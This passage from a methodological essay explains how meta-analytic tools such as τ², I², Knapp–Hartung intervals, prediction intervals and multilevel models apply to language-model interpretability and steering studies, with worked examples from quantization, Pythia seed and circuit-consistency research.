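If the *k* estimates differed only because of sampling error, Q would average about *k* − 1, which is 2 here. The actual Q is 10.5, of which Mistral contributes 8.5. Sampling error alone would produce a Q at least this high with a probability of about 0.005. A low Q would have been less informative, because the test often misses real differences when there are only a handful of studies. Deeks and colleagues advise against using the test to decide whether to assume a common effect.

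Medical reviewers have also assumed that every study shares one true effect, despite evidence to the contrary. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* describes a check of 31 Cochrane reviews that did not allow for heterogeneity. In 26 of them, the true effects may have differed moderately or a lot, which would make the published confidence intervals too narrow.

### Estimating τ² and re-weighting the models

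A random-effects model splits each estimate into three parts:

y = μ + u + e

Here μ is the average true effect, *u* is the difference between this model's true effect and that average, and *e* is sampling error. The variance of *u* is τ². In *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials* (1986), DerSimonian and Laird gave a way to estimate τ² without iteration. They re-examined eight medical reviews, most of which had pooled trials without first checking whether the effect was constant.

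Their formula follows from what Q should be when the true effects differ. Viechtbauer (2016) sets out the reasoning in training slides: the expected value of Q is then (*k* − 1) + cτ², where *c* depends only on the weights. Replacing the expected value with the observed one and solving for τ² gives

c = Σw − Σw² / Σw

τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / c, or 0 if this is negative

For the 4-bit models, *c* is 7,711 − 3,953 = 3,758, so τ² = 8.47 / 3,758 = 0.00225 and τ = 0.047. Because τ is a standard deviation on the same scale as the effect, the estimated spread between models is nearly five percentage points, which is as large as the whole performance drop from steering at full precision.

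The random-effects weights add τ² to each model's sampling variance:

w* = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

Since τ² is much bigger than any of the three sampling variances, the weights become more equal. Qwen's share falls from 68 to 39 per cent, while Llama's rises to 29 and Mistral's to 32. The average moves to −0.017, and its standard error nearly triples to 0.031. The resulting interval, from −0.067 to +0.034, matches the published one except for a rounding difference of 0.001 at the upper end.

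For the 8-bit models, the standard errors are 0.0129, 0.0239 and 0.0216, and Q is 1.27. Because Q is below 2, the estimate of τ² is zero. The weights therefore do not change, and the average is −0.010 with the published interval.

Statisticians have since developed better estimators of τ². Deeks and colleagues report that restricted maximum likelihood and a method by Paule and Mandel perform better in simulations, and restricted maximum likelihood is now the default in Cochrane's software. Bhandari and Wade use restricted maximum likelihood to combine the five runs within each model. In Cochrane's own meta-analyses, changing the estimator could change τ² considerably but seldom changed the average much.

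### Why I² does not measure how widely effects range

I² is the estimated share of the observed variation that comes from true differences:

I² = [Q − (k − 1)] / Q, or 0 if this is negative

For the 4-bit models this is 8.47 / 10.47 = 0.81, as published. An equivalent formula shows more clearly what the number means:

I² = τ² / (τ² + typical SE²)

The typical squared standard error here is 0.00053. Suppose that the models differed exactly as much as they seem to, with τ at 0.047, but that the measurements were more or less precise:

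| Standard errors | τ | I² |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.047 | 94% |
| As in the study | 0.047 | 81% |
| Twice as large | 0.047 | 51% |
| Three times as large | 0.047 | 32% |

The spread of true effects is the same in every row. I² changes because it measures that spread relative to the noise, so it tends towards 100 per cent as researchers run more prompts and the noise shrinks. This matters more in studies of language models than in studies of patients, because running another thousand prompts is easier than recruiting another thousand patients.

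*Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* points out that effects can therefore all be large and beneficial even when I² is high. Effects can also vary widely when I² is modest. *Heterogeneity*, a textbook chapter on common mistakes, gives the example of 17 trials of methylphenidate in adults with attention deficit disorder. I² was only 47 per cent, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.05 standard deviations in some populations, which a patient would hardly notice, to 0.95 in others.

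The quantization study's rule is vulnerable to this problem. The study would treat a pooled estimate as confirmatory only if I² was below 50 per cent and τ was no more than 0.058. The 4-bit pool meets the limit on τ but not the limit on I². If the runs had been three times as noisy and τ had come out the same, the pool would have met both. The limit on τ is the sensible part of the rule because it applies to a quantity that matters for steering. According to *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I 2 in Meta‐Analysis*, the developers of I² never meant its conventional thresholds to be used for deciding whether to pool.

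### What three models cannot settle

Another weakness of the published pooled intervals is that they match a calculation using the multiplier 1.645, which is correct only if τ² is known. Three models provide a very poor estimate of τ², and Viechtbauer shows that treating the estimated weights as known makes the standard error too small on average. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, report that the conventional approach often has the wrong false-positive rate, and they recommend what is usually called the Knapp–Hartung correction.

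The correction changes the interval in two ways. It takes its multiplier from a t distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, which for three models and a 90 per cent interval is 2.920. It also rescales the standard error by how much the estimates actually scatter:

q = Σw*(y − μ)² / (k − 1)

interval = μ ± t × √q × SE

For the 4-bit models, *q* is almost exactly 1, and the interval widens to −0.107 to +0.073. For the 8-bit models, *q* is 0.64, because the three estimates happen to be closer together than expected from their standard errors. The correction then makes the standard error smaller. To prevent this, a modified version replaces *q* with 1 whenever *q* is below 1.

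| 90 per cent interval for the average | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Published | −0.026 to +0.007 | −0.067 to +0.033 |
| Knapp–Hartung (recalculated) | −0.033 to +0.014 | −0.107 to +0.073 |
| Modified Knapp–Hartung (recalculated) | −0.039 to +0.020 | −0.107 to +0.073 |

Both corrected 8-bit intervals extend below −0.03, so the label changes from Equivalent to Inconclusive. Which method is right for three models is debatable. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, simulated 10,000 meta-analyses for each of many combinations of size, precision and heterogeneity. The plain correction gave too many false positives when the standard errors varied widely. The modified one rarely did, but it was very conservative with few studies. The largest standard error among the 8-bit models is almost twice the smallest, which favours the modified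 version. Bhandari and Wade also use it to combine the five runs within a model.

However, Deeks and colleagues warn that with two or three studies the correction can produce absurdly wide intervals, and they recommend reporting both corrected and conventional results. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017) recommend the same in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*. Cochrane's software suggests the correction only when the estimate of τ² is above zero, so it would leave the 8-bit interval as published. Statisticians are still proposing new methods for small numbers of studies, including the two in *Novel approaches for random-effects meta-analysis of a small number of studies*.

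Some of the disagreement goes away once the claim is specific. *Statistical Models for Meta-Analysis* describes a "fixed-effects" analysis, in the plural, which lets the true effects differ but applies only to the studies included. Read that way, the published 8-bit interval is a reasonable statement about a weighted average of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, which is presumably what "descriptive" means. It does not establish equivalence for models in general. But even the widest interval in the table has an upper limit of +0.020, so the data count against the main practical worry that 8-bit storage makes the downsides of steering much larger on average.

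An estimate of zero for τ² is also less certain than it looks. One way to get an interval for τ is to recompute Q with the weights 1 / (SE² + τ²) for many trial values of τ² and keep those for which Q is within the range expected by chance. The 95 per cent interval for τ runs from 0 to about 0.11 for the 8-bit models and from about 0.014 to 0.34 for the 4-bit models. Deeks and colleagues consider such intervals informative only from about five studies. The 4-bit interval shows why, since a standard deviation of 0.34 would mean that compression routinely changes steering's effect on accuracy by a third of the entire accuracy scale. Röver and colleagues give a medical example with three studies of a gene in childhood arthritis. The estimated τ² was zero, but the interval extended to an I² of 90 per cent, and whether the gene had a significant effect depended on whether the modified correction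 or one of the other two methods was used.

### Predicting the next model

Someone about to steer a compressed model that was not in the study needs the likely range for that model, and the average is only part of the answer. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argued that meta-analyses often leave out this key result and proposed a simple prediction interval:

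prediction interval = μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE² reflects uncertainty about the average, and τ² reflects how far a new model may lie from it. Studying more models shrinks SE² towards zero but does not shrink τ². A meta-analysis of a hundred models could therefore have a very narrow confidence interval but a wide prediction interval.

For the 4-bit models, the square root is √(0.00225 + 0.00095) = 0.057. With two degrees of freedom, the 90 per cent prediction interval runs from −0.18 to +0.15. This rules out almost nothing, because 4-bit storage could reduce a new model's loss from steering by 18 percentage points or increase it by 15, while the loss for a full-precision model is only 2 to 5 points.

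This width depends on a conventional choice of distribution. Higgins and colleagues used a t distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom, which for three models gives −0.37 to +0.34. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* finds no convincing theoretical basis for *k* − 2 and notes that one software package uses the normal distribution, which here gives −0.11 to +0.08. The Cochrane handbook now uses *k* − 1 and encourages prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies. All versions assume that true effects follow a normal distribution, and three models are too few to check this. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* recommends also giving an interval for τ, since a prediction interval does not show how uncertain τ is. When the estimate of τ² is zero, as for the 8-bit models, *Heterogeneity*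 advises leaving out the prediction interval.

If the true τ is 0.047 and the measurements stay as precise as they are, about eleven models would be enough to fit the interval for the average inside the ±0.03 margin, provided the estimate was exactly zero. If the estimate stayed at the observed −0.017, it would take more than forty.

### Several effects from one model

Interpretability papers often report many effects from the same network, such as one for each layer, prompt set or method. These estimates share a model and often the same prompts, so their errors and true effects are correlated. If a model contributes *m* effects, each with variance *v* and correlation ρ with the others, the variance of their average is

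v × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

If ten effects each have variance *v* and every pair has a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their mean is 0.82*v*. Treating them as independent would give 0.10*v*. The ten effects contain about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

In the quantization study, each model contributes an 8-bit and a 4-bit contrast, and both subtract the same full-precision measurement. If that measurement came out too high by chance, both contrasts would be too low. A synthesis that treated the six contrasts as independent studies would count the error in each model's full-precision measurement twice.

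One remedy is to combine the effects within each model first and then pool the models, which is how the study handles its five runs. A multilevel model does both at once:

y = μ + u(model) + d(effect within model) + e

It estimates separate variances for *u*, which all effects from one model share, and for *d*, which is specific to each effect. I² then splits into two parts. *Performance adaptations to speed, agility, and quickness training in team-sport athletes*, a review of training studies, reports one part for variation between studies and one for variation within them. In a synthesis of patching effects, these parts could separate differences between language models from differences between layers. The basic version still treats the sampling errors *e* as independent, which is false if every effect was measured on the same prompts, so the analyst has to supply or guess their correlations.

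Robust variance estimation avoids the guess. The analyst calculates the average with any reasonable weights, takes each estimate's distance *r* from that average, and adds up the weighted distances within each model before squaring:

Var(average) = Σ over models [Σ within model (w × r)]² / (Σw)²

If two effects from one model are both 0.05 too high, with equal weights of 1, they contribute 0.10² = 0.01 to the sum in the numerator. Squaring them separately would give only 0.005. The formula therefore accounts for whatever correlation exists, but it needs a fair number of models. Applied to the three 4-bit contrasts, it gives a standard error of 0.025, smaller than the random-effects figure of 0.031, which was itself doubtful. Analysts use small-sample corrections for this reason, but these can't make up for having only three models.

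The same limit applies to the twelve combinations that Bhandari and Wade plan to pool, which will come from four models and three behaviours. Their rule sensibly caps variation between models and between behaviours separately. But if the models' true contrasts, averaged over behaviours, varied with a τ of 0.047, the average across four models would be uncertain by at least 0.056 in each direction, even with perfect measurements. The result could then describe those four models but could not establish equivalence to within 0.03 for other models.

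### Explaining the differences with meta-regression

Meta-regression tries to explain heterogeneity by letting the effect depend on a moderator *x*, such as model size:

y = β₀ + β₁x + u + e

The weights are the same as before, except that τ² is now the variation that the moderator doesn't explain. The slope β₁ is the expected change in the effect for each one-unit increase in *x*. A moderator can also be a category, such as the steering method. β₁ is then the difference in the expected effect between two groups of studies.

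Removing Mistral from the 4-bit results changes the pooled contrast from negative to +0.014, with a conventional interval from −0.007 to +0.035. Storing Mistral in 4 bits had already lowered its unsteered accuracy from 0.54 to 0.35, and Bhandari and Wade suggest this partly explains its result, because steering had less accuracy left to reduce. The accuracy of Qwen and Llama stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 at every precision.

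A floor of this kind can explain at most part of the −0.080 estimate. It could shrink the loss in mathematics performance from steering to zero, but that loss was no more than 0.05 at full precision, so the contrast would not go below about −0.05. An estimate of −0.080 would mean that steering made 4-bit Mistral better at mathematics. Sampling error may explain the rest, since the interval for Mistral reaches up to −0.024.

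The choice of scale can also create heterogeneity. DerSimonian and Laird point out that an effect must vary as a difference if it is constant as a ratio. If steering always removed 5 per cent of a model's accuracy, accuracy would fall by 0.027 for full-precision Mistral and 0.018 for 4-bit Mistral, a contrast of about −0.01, while the contrasts for Qwen and Llama would be close to zero. A ratio might therefore be a better scale for a synthesis, but using it would remove only a small part of this disagreement.

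A line fitted through the three contrasts with unsteered accuracy as the moderator would fit very well, but so would a line for almost anything else that sets Mistral apart, including its developer and its having the fewest parameters of the three. Deeks and colleagues recommend at least ten studies for each moderator, and more if its values are unevenly spread. They also describe a problem that applies here. The loss in accuracy is the unsteered accuracy minus the steered accuracy, so a model that scores high by luck before steering will appear to lose more. This alone produces a correlation between unsteered accuracy and the loss, which would appear as a finding in an ordinary meta-regression.

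Even with enough models, a meta-regression compares studies that may differ in many ways at once. If the larger models in a synthesis also come from the laboratories that use longer prompts, the regression can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of prompt length. Comparisons within a study are safer. Bhandari and Wade tested the same model at three precisions with the same contrast texts and problems, and learned more about precision than they could have from thirty papers that each tested one precision on a different model.

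### When to refuse to pool

According to *Heterogeneity*, when someone at a conference asked Nan Laird how much heterogeneity is too much, she showed a photograph of the sign outside New Cuyama. The sign lists the town's population (562), its elevation in feet (2,150) and the year it was founded (1951), and gives their total as 4,663.

Studies need a common estimand before their results can be meaningfully averaged, even if I² is low. The estimand can be broad. Deeks and colleagues note that mixing apples and oranges is a mistake for someone interested in apples, but may be fine for a question about fruit. Similarly, an average over several steering methods can answer a question about steering in general, if that is what someone wants to know. An average of noising and denoising effects doesn't answer any question that anyone has asked. A random-effects model would not fix this, because it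 would treat the difference between the two measures as heterogeneity, as though the networks themselves varied.

The steering study also includes a case where the effect size itself was unreliable. Besides sentiment, Bhandari and Wade steered the length of reasoning in four models. Strong steering made the output collapse, and the models either stopped at once or rambled on to the length limit. The formula for matching strengths treated this collapse as the most extreme effect, and in all 60 runs the point at half of that effect fell at the edge of the collapse. The average cost was 0.080 in runs with a clean measurement around that point and 0.529 in runs where at least 30 per cent of the outputs had failed. Bhandari and Wade declined to draw any confirmatory conclusion from these costs. A meta-analyst working only from a table of contrasts and standard errors could not have detected the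 problem.

Researchers disagree about how to handle results that share an estimand but point in different directions. Deeks and colleagues say that an average may mislead in this case and that a review need not include a meta-analysis. *Heterogeneity* argues that a meta-analysis is meant to describe the pattern of effects, so it should report variation. Its example is a drug whose average effect on blood pressure was close to zero, with benefit in an estimated 60 per cent of populations and harm in the rest. The average was useless, but doctors could see from the range what they needed to find out next.

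That reply works only when there are enough studies to estimate the range. The blood-pressure analysis had 27. With three 4-bit models, two near +0.01 and one at −0.08, neither the average nor the range is reliable. Excluding the model at −0.08 because of its result would bias the answer. It is better to report the three estimates with their intervals and no pooled figure.

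## Differences between models

Three compressed models were too few to show how much the downsides of steering vary from model to model. To estimate that variation, researchers need to test more models and decide what population those models represent.

A model instance is one trained network, with a particular architecture, training data and random seed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that researchers study a few instances to learn about language models in general, but find it hard to specify which population they mean or why their models represent it. A finding about GPT-2 small might hold only for that set of weights, or it might also hold for every network trained by the same recipe, for all small models that use the transformer architecture (as most current language models do), or for anything that learns to predict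 text.

### Five ways in which mechanisms can correspond

Before asking whether a mechanism recurs, researchers have to decide what would count as the same mechanism. The attention heads in a layer have no natural order, so there is no reason for head 2 in layer 3 to do the same job in two networks, even if the networks differ only in their seed. Trott lists five ways in which mechanisms can correspond:

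- Function: components in both networks do the same job, wherever they are. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it then, exist in models of various sizes.
- Position: the components are in the same layer, or at a similar depth relative to the whole network. Induction heads tend to have similar relative depths.
- Development: the components emerge at a similar point in training. Several specialised circuits begin to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens.
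- Relation: the components connect to others in the same way. An induction head works together with a head that attends to the previous token.
- Configuration: the weights or activations have the same geometry. Trott describes this kind only in general terms, but the five evenly spaced vectors that Wu and colleagues found in networks trained on S5 would be an example.

Trott regards function as probably the only indispensable kind. The others can strengthen the case that two circuits are really alike.

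How a study identifies a component also determines what a meta-analysis can average. Across models trained from different seeds, it can average the effect of ablating the most important head for a given task, but not the effect of ablating head 2 in layer 3, because that head need not play the same role in each model. Researchers who pick the head with the largest effect should measure that effect again on new prompts, because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high.

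### Attention to the previous token in 36 networks

Trott compared the development and position of attention heads that attend to the previous token across networks. This behaviour is simple and useful for predicting text, so it should be among the behaviours most likely to recur. The networks came from Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout training. Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and ran each network at 16 checkpoints on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

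For a head *h* and a sentence of *n* tokens, the score is

R_h = [A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + … + A_h(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

where A_h(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token *i* to token *j*. A head that always looks exactly one token back scores 1. The analysis of timing uses the highest score in each network at each checkpoint.

Scores rose sharply at nearly the same point in training across networks, around step 1,000 of 143,000, or after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 networks, with the logarithm of the training step as its only predictor, had an R² of 0.95 and placed the onset between about 512 and 2,000 steps. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for networks of the same size with different seeds and 0.95 for networks of different sizes.

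These figures make the agreement look somewhat closer than it is. Curves that all start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly even if they differ in detail. The checkpoints are also sparse, with none between steps 512 and 1,000, so the experiment could not detect small differences in timing.

Position was less regular. In the 14M networks, the strongest heads tended to appear in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was some evidence of a peak in the middle layers, and later layers attended less to the previous token on average. Trott also tried other measures, such as dividing attention to the previous token by attention to the current one, and these changed the results for position but not for timing.

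In larger networks, the attention began earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The peak rose by 0.07 (standard error 0.01) for each unit of log size, or each tenfold increase in parameters if the logarithm is base 10. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because the peak is the best score among 24 heads in the smallest networks and 384 in the largest, and the best score tends to be higher among more heads even if the heads are no different in kind. The regression also covers only four sizes across its 36 networks, so a peculiarity of one size could distort the trend.

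Trott measured where the heads look, and did not test whether the networks depend on them.

### What changes with the seed

The extra Pythia networks come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which trained nine new seeds at each of five sizes. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the way the training text is shuffled and packed into batches, so comparing seeds cannot separate their effects. Networks of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests but often chose different answers. Their agreement with the original network, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), settled at about 0.5. Two of the 410M runs had spikes in their loss and were outliers in accuracy. With only one seed per size, a meta-analyst could easily mistake such an outlier for an effect of size.

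Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same contrast between timing and position in a more complicated ability. They looked for heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words by attending to a clue, such as "marinated" before "lamb". In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, attention to the clue changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest, so the average layer, about 3.5, doesn't describe any of them.

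Rivière and Trott also disabled the heads they had identified in the original 14M and 410M networks, and measured the drop in the share of variance in human judgments of meaning that each model's activations explain. Relative to disabling control heads, they reported a drop about 30 times larger in the 14M network (0.03) than in the 410M network (0.001). The larger figure seems to come from the small network's best layer, while the smaller one is an average over layers, and the best layer of the large network showed no effect. They suggest that several heads in the larger network perform overlapping functions. If so, a small average effect in large models would not show that the mechanism is unimportant there.

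Individual neurons recur even less reliably. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five seeds under the most favourable conditions, with the same architecture and training data. For each neuron, they searched every other network for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation obtainable from random mixtures of neurons:

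excess correlation = average best match among neurons − average best match among random mixtures

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" classed a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold the paper acknowledges has no principled basis. Only 1.23 per cent of neurons met this threshold in GPT-2 medium, 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small are of similar size, so size alone cannot explain why the percentage is about three times as high in GPT-2 small.

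The few neurons that recur across models seem to matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 networks, found that ablating these universal neurons significantly increased the loss, and that over 80 per cent of them remained universal at later checkpoints. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped a language model's overall structure instead of individual neurons, and found it strikingly similar across four seeds.

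Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generalize from such results in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They argue that an explanation may remain stable at the level of an algorithm while the components that carry it out change. Likewise, separately trained sparse autoencoders may find different individual features that span much the same set of directions. They base this argument on a few earlier studies, and part of the pattern is automatic, since a looser description is easier for two networks to share. For example, two networks that both contain a previous-token head may not both have one in layer 3. A synthesis that reports low heterogeneity should therefore also report how specifically it described the mechanism.

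### Circuits across training and scale

Most of the evidence that algorithms are stable comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues' *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They searched for circuits for indirect object identification and three other simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. Each circuit was the smallest they could find that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

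Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a "name mover", which copies the right name to the output, after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped doing this after 30 billion. The model still performed the task because other heads took over. To test whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues worked out three steps of the indirect-object algorithm in the fully trained 160M model. They then measured how much of each step's effect ran through the expected heads in five models from 160M to 2.8B. The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the final step, with no dramatic shifts during training. The models differed slightly; for example, the 160M circuit lacked a type of head that the larger ones used.

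Circuits tended to have more components in larger models. The correlation between circuit size and model size was 0.6 for gendered pronouns, 0.72 for both indirect objects and subject–verb agreement, and 0.9 for completing dates. Each correlation is based on only six sizes of Pythia model. With so few points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.6 runs from about −0.4 to 0.95, and only the result for dates is clearly above zero.

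Tigges and colleagues note that all their models share an architecture and a training set-up, and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Later work shows that even one of their own tasks can involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also explains the model's behaviour on another version, such as active and passive sentences. The tests covered 136 pairs of versions across four tasks and three models. On indirect object identification, every model had pairs for which neither circuit worked on the other version. On entity binding, where a model must track which property belongs to which thing, this happened only in Qwen2.5 7B. Models can therefore differ in how many mechanisms they use for a task, as well as in which ones.

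### Steering methods across model families

The widest comparison of model families concerns steering. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods that earlier studies had tried on only a handful of models. One of them, DoLa, compares a model's final predictions with those that an earlier layer would make, and favours tokens whose probability has risen. It is meant to make answers more factual. The original study reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues applied DoLa to ten models and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions:

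| Model | Accuracy without DoLa | Accuracy with DoLa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 | +0.06 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 | +0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 | −0.03 |
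| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 | −0.05 |

The average change is −0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between models. If the ten models were independent, a rough 90 per cent prediction interval for the next model would run from −0.06 to +0.06. The original finding in Llama 7B lies at the upper end of that range. The true changes may be slightly worse, because Da Silva and colleagues report the settings that gave each model its highest accuracy. The three models that lost accuracy were also the three that scored highest without DoLa, but they differ from the others in several ways, and ten models are too few to show which difference matters.

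The other two methods try to capture a task in a vector. A model sees worked examples, such as pairs of opposites, and the researcher takes activations from that run. They then insert these into a run without examples to see whether the model still performs the task. A function vector combines the average outputs of selected attention heads, while a task vector replaces the whole activation at one layer. Da Silva and colleagues tried these methods on 11 tasks in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded how often a vector recovered more than a given share of the accuracy that the model achieves with five examples:

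| Method | More than 50% recovered | More than 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% of model–task pairs | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the methods are "extremely brittle". The range is wide, but the table does not show how much of it is heterogeneity. Each function vector was tested on only 50 word pairs, so the standard error of an accuracy can be as high as 0.07, and a gap of almost 0.2 between two models could be due to chance. The search for the best settings, however, makes the methods look better than they are, because it tried 64 combinations at every layer and kept the highest score, which will be too high on average. The percentages in the table cannot be converted into an average effect or a τ², so a meta-analysis would need the separate accuracies,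 which Da Silva and colleagues have released.

Trott's experiment also covered 36 networks, but they all came from one family, with nine seeds at each size, so it can't show how families differ. The steering sample covers 14 families, but its design can't separate the effect of the seed from the effects of other differences between models.

### Coding the models

A meta-analysis that covers both kinds of study needs to record the seed, size and family of every model instance. Seeds belong to a size and sizes belong to a family, so a multilevel model can estimate a separate variance for each level. The other columns are possible moderators:

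| Model instance | Family | Size | Seed | Training data | Architecture | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M, seed 3 | Pythia | 14M | 3 | The Pile | Transformer | None |
| Pythia-410M, seed 3 | Pythia | 410M | 3 | The Pile | Transformer | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3 | 8B | One public run | Not public | Transformer | Instruction-tuned |
| Gemma 3 27B IT | Gemma 3 | 27B | One public run | Not public | Transformer | Instruction-tuned |

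The nesting is not always perfect. The Pythia release includes a shuffled dataset for each seed, so networks with the same seed number but different sizes were apparently trained on the same text in the same order. The seed number is therefore worth recording as a separate grouping.

Analysts should compare models of different sizes within the same family. Suppose an effect is 0.5 in a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.6 in one with 4 billion from the same family, while in a second family it is 0.2 at 12 billion and 0.3 at 27 billion. The effect increases with size in both families, yet a single line fitted to all four points slopes downward. To avoid this, the analyst can enter each family's average log size as one moderator and the difference between each model's log size and that average as another.

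Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, estimated the effect of model size within families. They asked eight instruction-tuned models to rate states such as happiness from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with probes for the same states. For wellbeing, ratings in all eight models were higher when the probe score before the question was higher, by 0.05 to 0.18 standard deviations for each standard deviation of probe score. This association did not grow with size between 1 and 27 billion parameters. The sample included only one Qwen model, so the size estimate depends entirely on the three Llama and four Gemma models.

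Post-training is further training that turns a text predictor into a product such as a chatbot. Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models, whereas task vectors worked worse. A meta-analysis that includes post-training as a moderator therefore needs to estimate its effect separately for each method, or the two effects may cancel out.

The evidence on architecture is limited. Da Silva and colleagues compared their models on properties such as number of layers, number of heads and type of attention, and found no clear pattern. They had only 14 model families for at least eight properties, far fewer than the ten per property that Deeks and colleagues recommend, so this is weak evidence that architecture is unimportant. They also studied only transformers. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering vectors and several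 other techniques, with varying success, to Mamba and RWKV, which process text differently from transformers.

Training data is the hardest moderator to study because it rarely varies by itself. All Pythia models share the same training text, while model families usually differ in data, architecture and training method at once. Separating these causes would require training otherwise identical models on different data.

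### Shared ancestry and convenience samples

Results from two models can have a common cause. All Pythia models were trained on the same mix of text in batches of the same size, which might explain why their attention heads emerge on the same schedule. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often the training data require them. A post-trained model starts from the weights of its base model, so a synthesis that includes both counts one pre-training run twice. Developers also train some models, including Gemma 2 9B, to imitate another model's predictions, which may pass on some of that model's quirks.

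Related models add less evidence than independent ones. Suppose the true effects in two models from the same family have a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration. The formula for correlated effects then implies that, for estimating an average across families, 36 models spread evenly over 14 families provide about as much information as 20 independent models, while 36 models from one family provide about as much as two. Analysts should therefore record each model's parent and training data where these are public, and check whether the conclusion holds when they leave out one family at a time.

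Even a large sample of independent model families can be biased, because researchers study the models they can download and afford to run. Trott notes that developers release models for commercial or research reasons, without trying to cover the range of possible models. The Pythia seeds stop at 410 million parameters because of the cost of training. Ten seeds of a model with the Llama 2 7B architecture exist, but van der Wal and colleagues report that the checkpoints are not public. The sample shrinks further when models can't do the task being studied. Tigges and colleagues had to leave Pythia-70M out of their comparison of the indirect-object algorithm because it never learned the task.

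A prediction interval from such a sample applies to another model chosen in the same way, which usually means another small, open transformer. A regression on model size can extrapolate to larger models, but the data cannot show whether the trend stays linear at those sizes. The 30-fold difference between two Pythia models is a reason for caution, especially since even the larger one is far smaller than the 70-billion-parameter models in the steering study.

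### When only one model matters

Some researchers only want to explain one deployed model, as a doctor wants to treat one patient. Trott accepts that such work need not generalise, but argues that the field as a whole aims at general claims and that its work would be much easier if mechanisms recurred across models. Another objection is that automated methods will soon make it easy to analyse every new model from scratch. Trott replies that researchers would then have many separate results and still need a way to describe how the models differ.

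Pooling can also improve the estimate for a single model. If *y* is the effect measured in that model, and other models have an average effect of μ with a standard deviation of τ, the combined estimate is

estimate = (y / SE² + μ / τ²) / (1 / SE² + 1 / τ²)

Suppose a small test on the deployed model gives an effect of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.10, while other models average 0.20 with a τ of 0.10. The combined estimate is 0.30. With enough prompts to reduce the standard error to 0.02, the combined estimate would be 0.39, and the other models would barely affect it. Pooling is therefore most useful when access is limited or tests are expensive. It also depends on the deployed model resembling the others, which is doubtful if the deployed model is much larger.

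Results from other models can also help researchers decide what to test. For example, default function vectors recovered more than 90 per cent of the accuracy in only a fifth of cases, so a researcher who knows this will check the method on the deployed model before relying on it. If several teams have studied the same model with different prompts, a meta-analysis can combine their results without assuming anything about other models. But developers often keep training deployed models, so the analyst also has to record which version each team used.

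## Differences between explanation methods, prompts and analysis choices

Two teams can study the same model on the same task and get different results, for example because one patches components while the other estimates their effects from gradients. Whether a meta-analysis should average those results depends on why they differ.

| What differs | Example | Can a synthesis pool the results? |
|---|---|---|
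| Only the error | Exact patching and a fast approximation to it | Yes, after checking the approximation for bias |
| The quantity estimated | Noising and denoising, or probing and steering | No, each needs its own analysis |
| A setting of one method | Random seed, sample of prompts, type of corrupted input | Only if the setting leaves the estimand unchanged |

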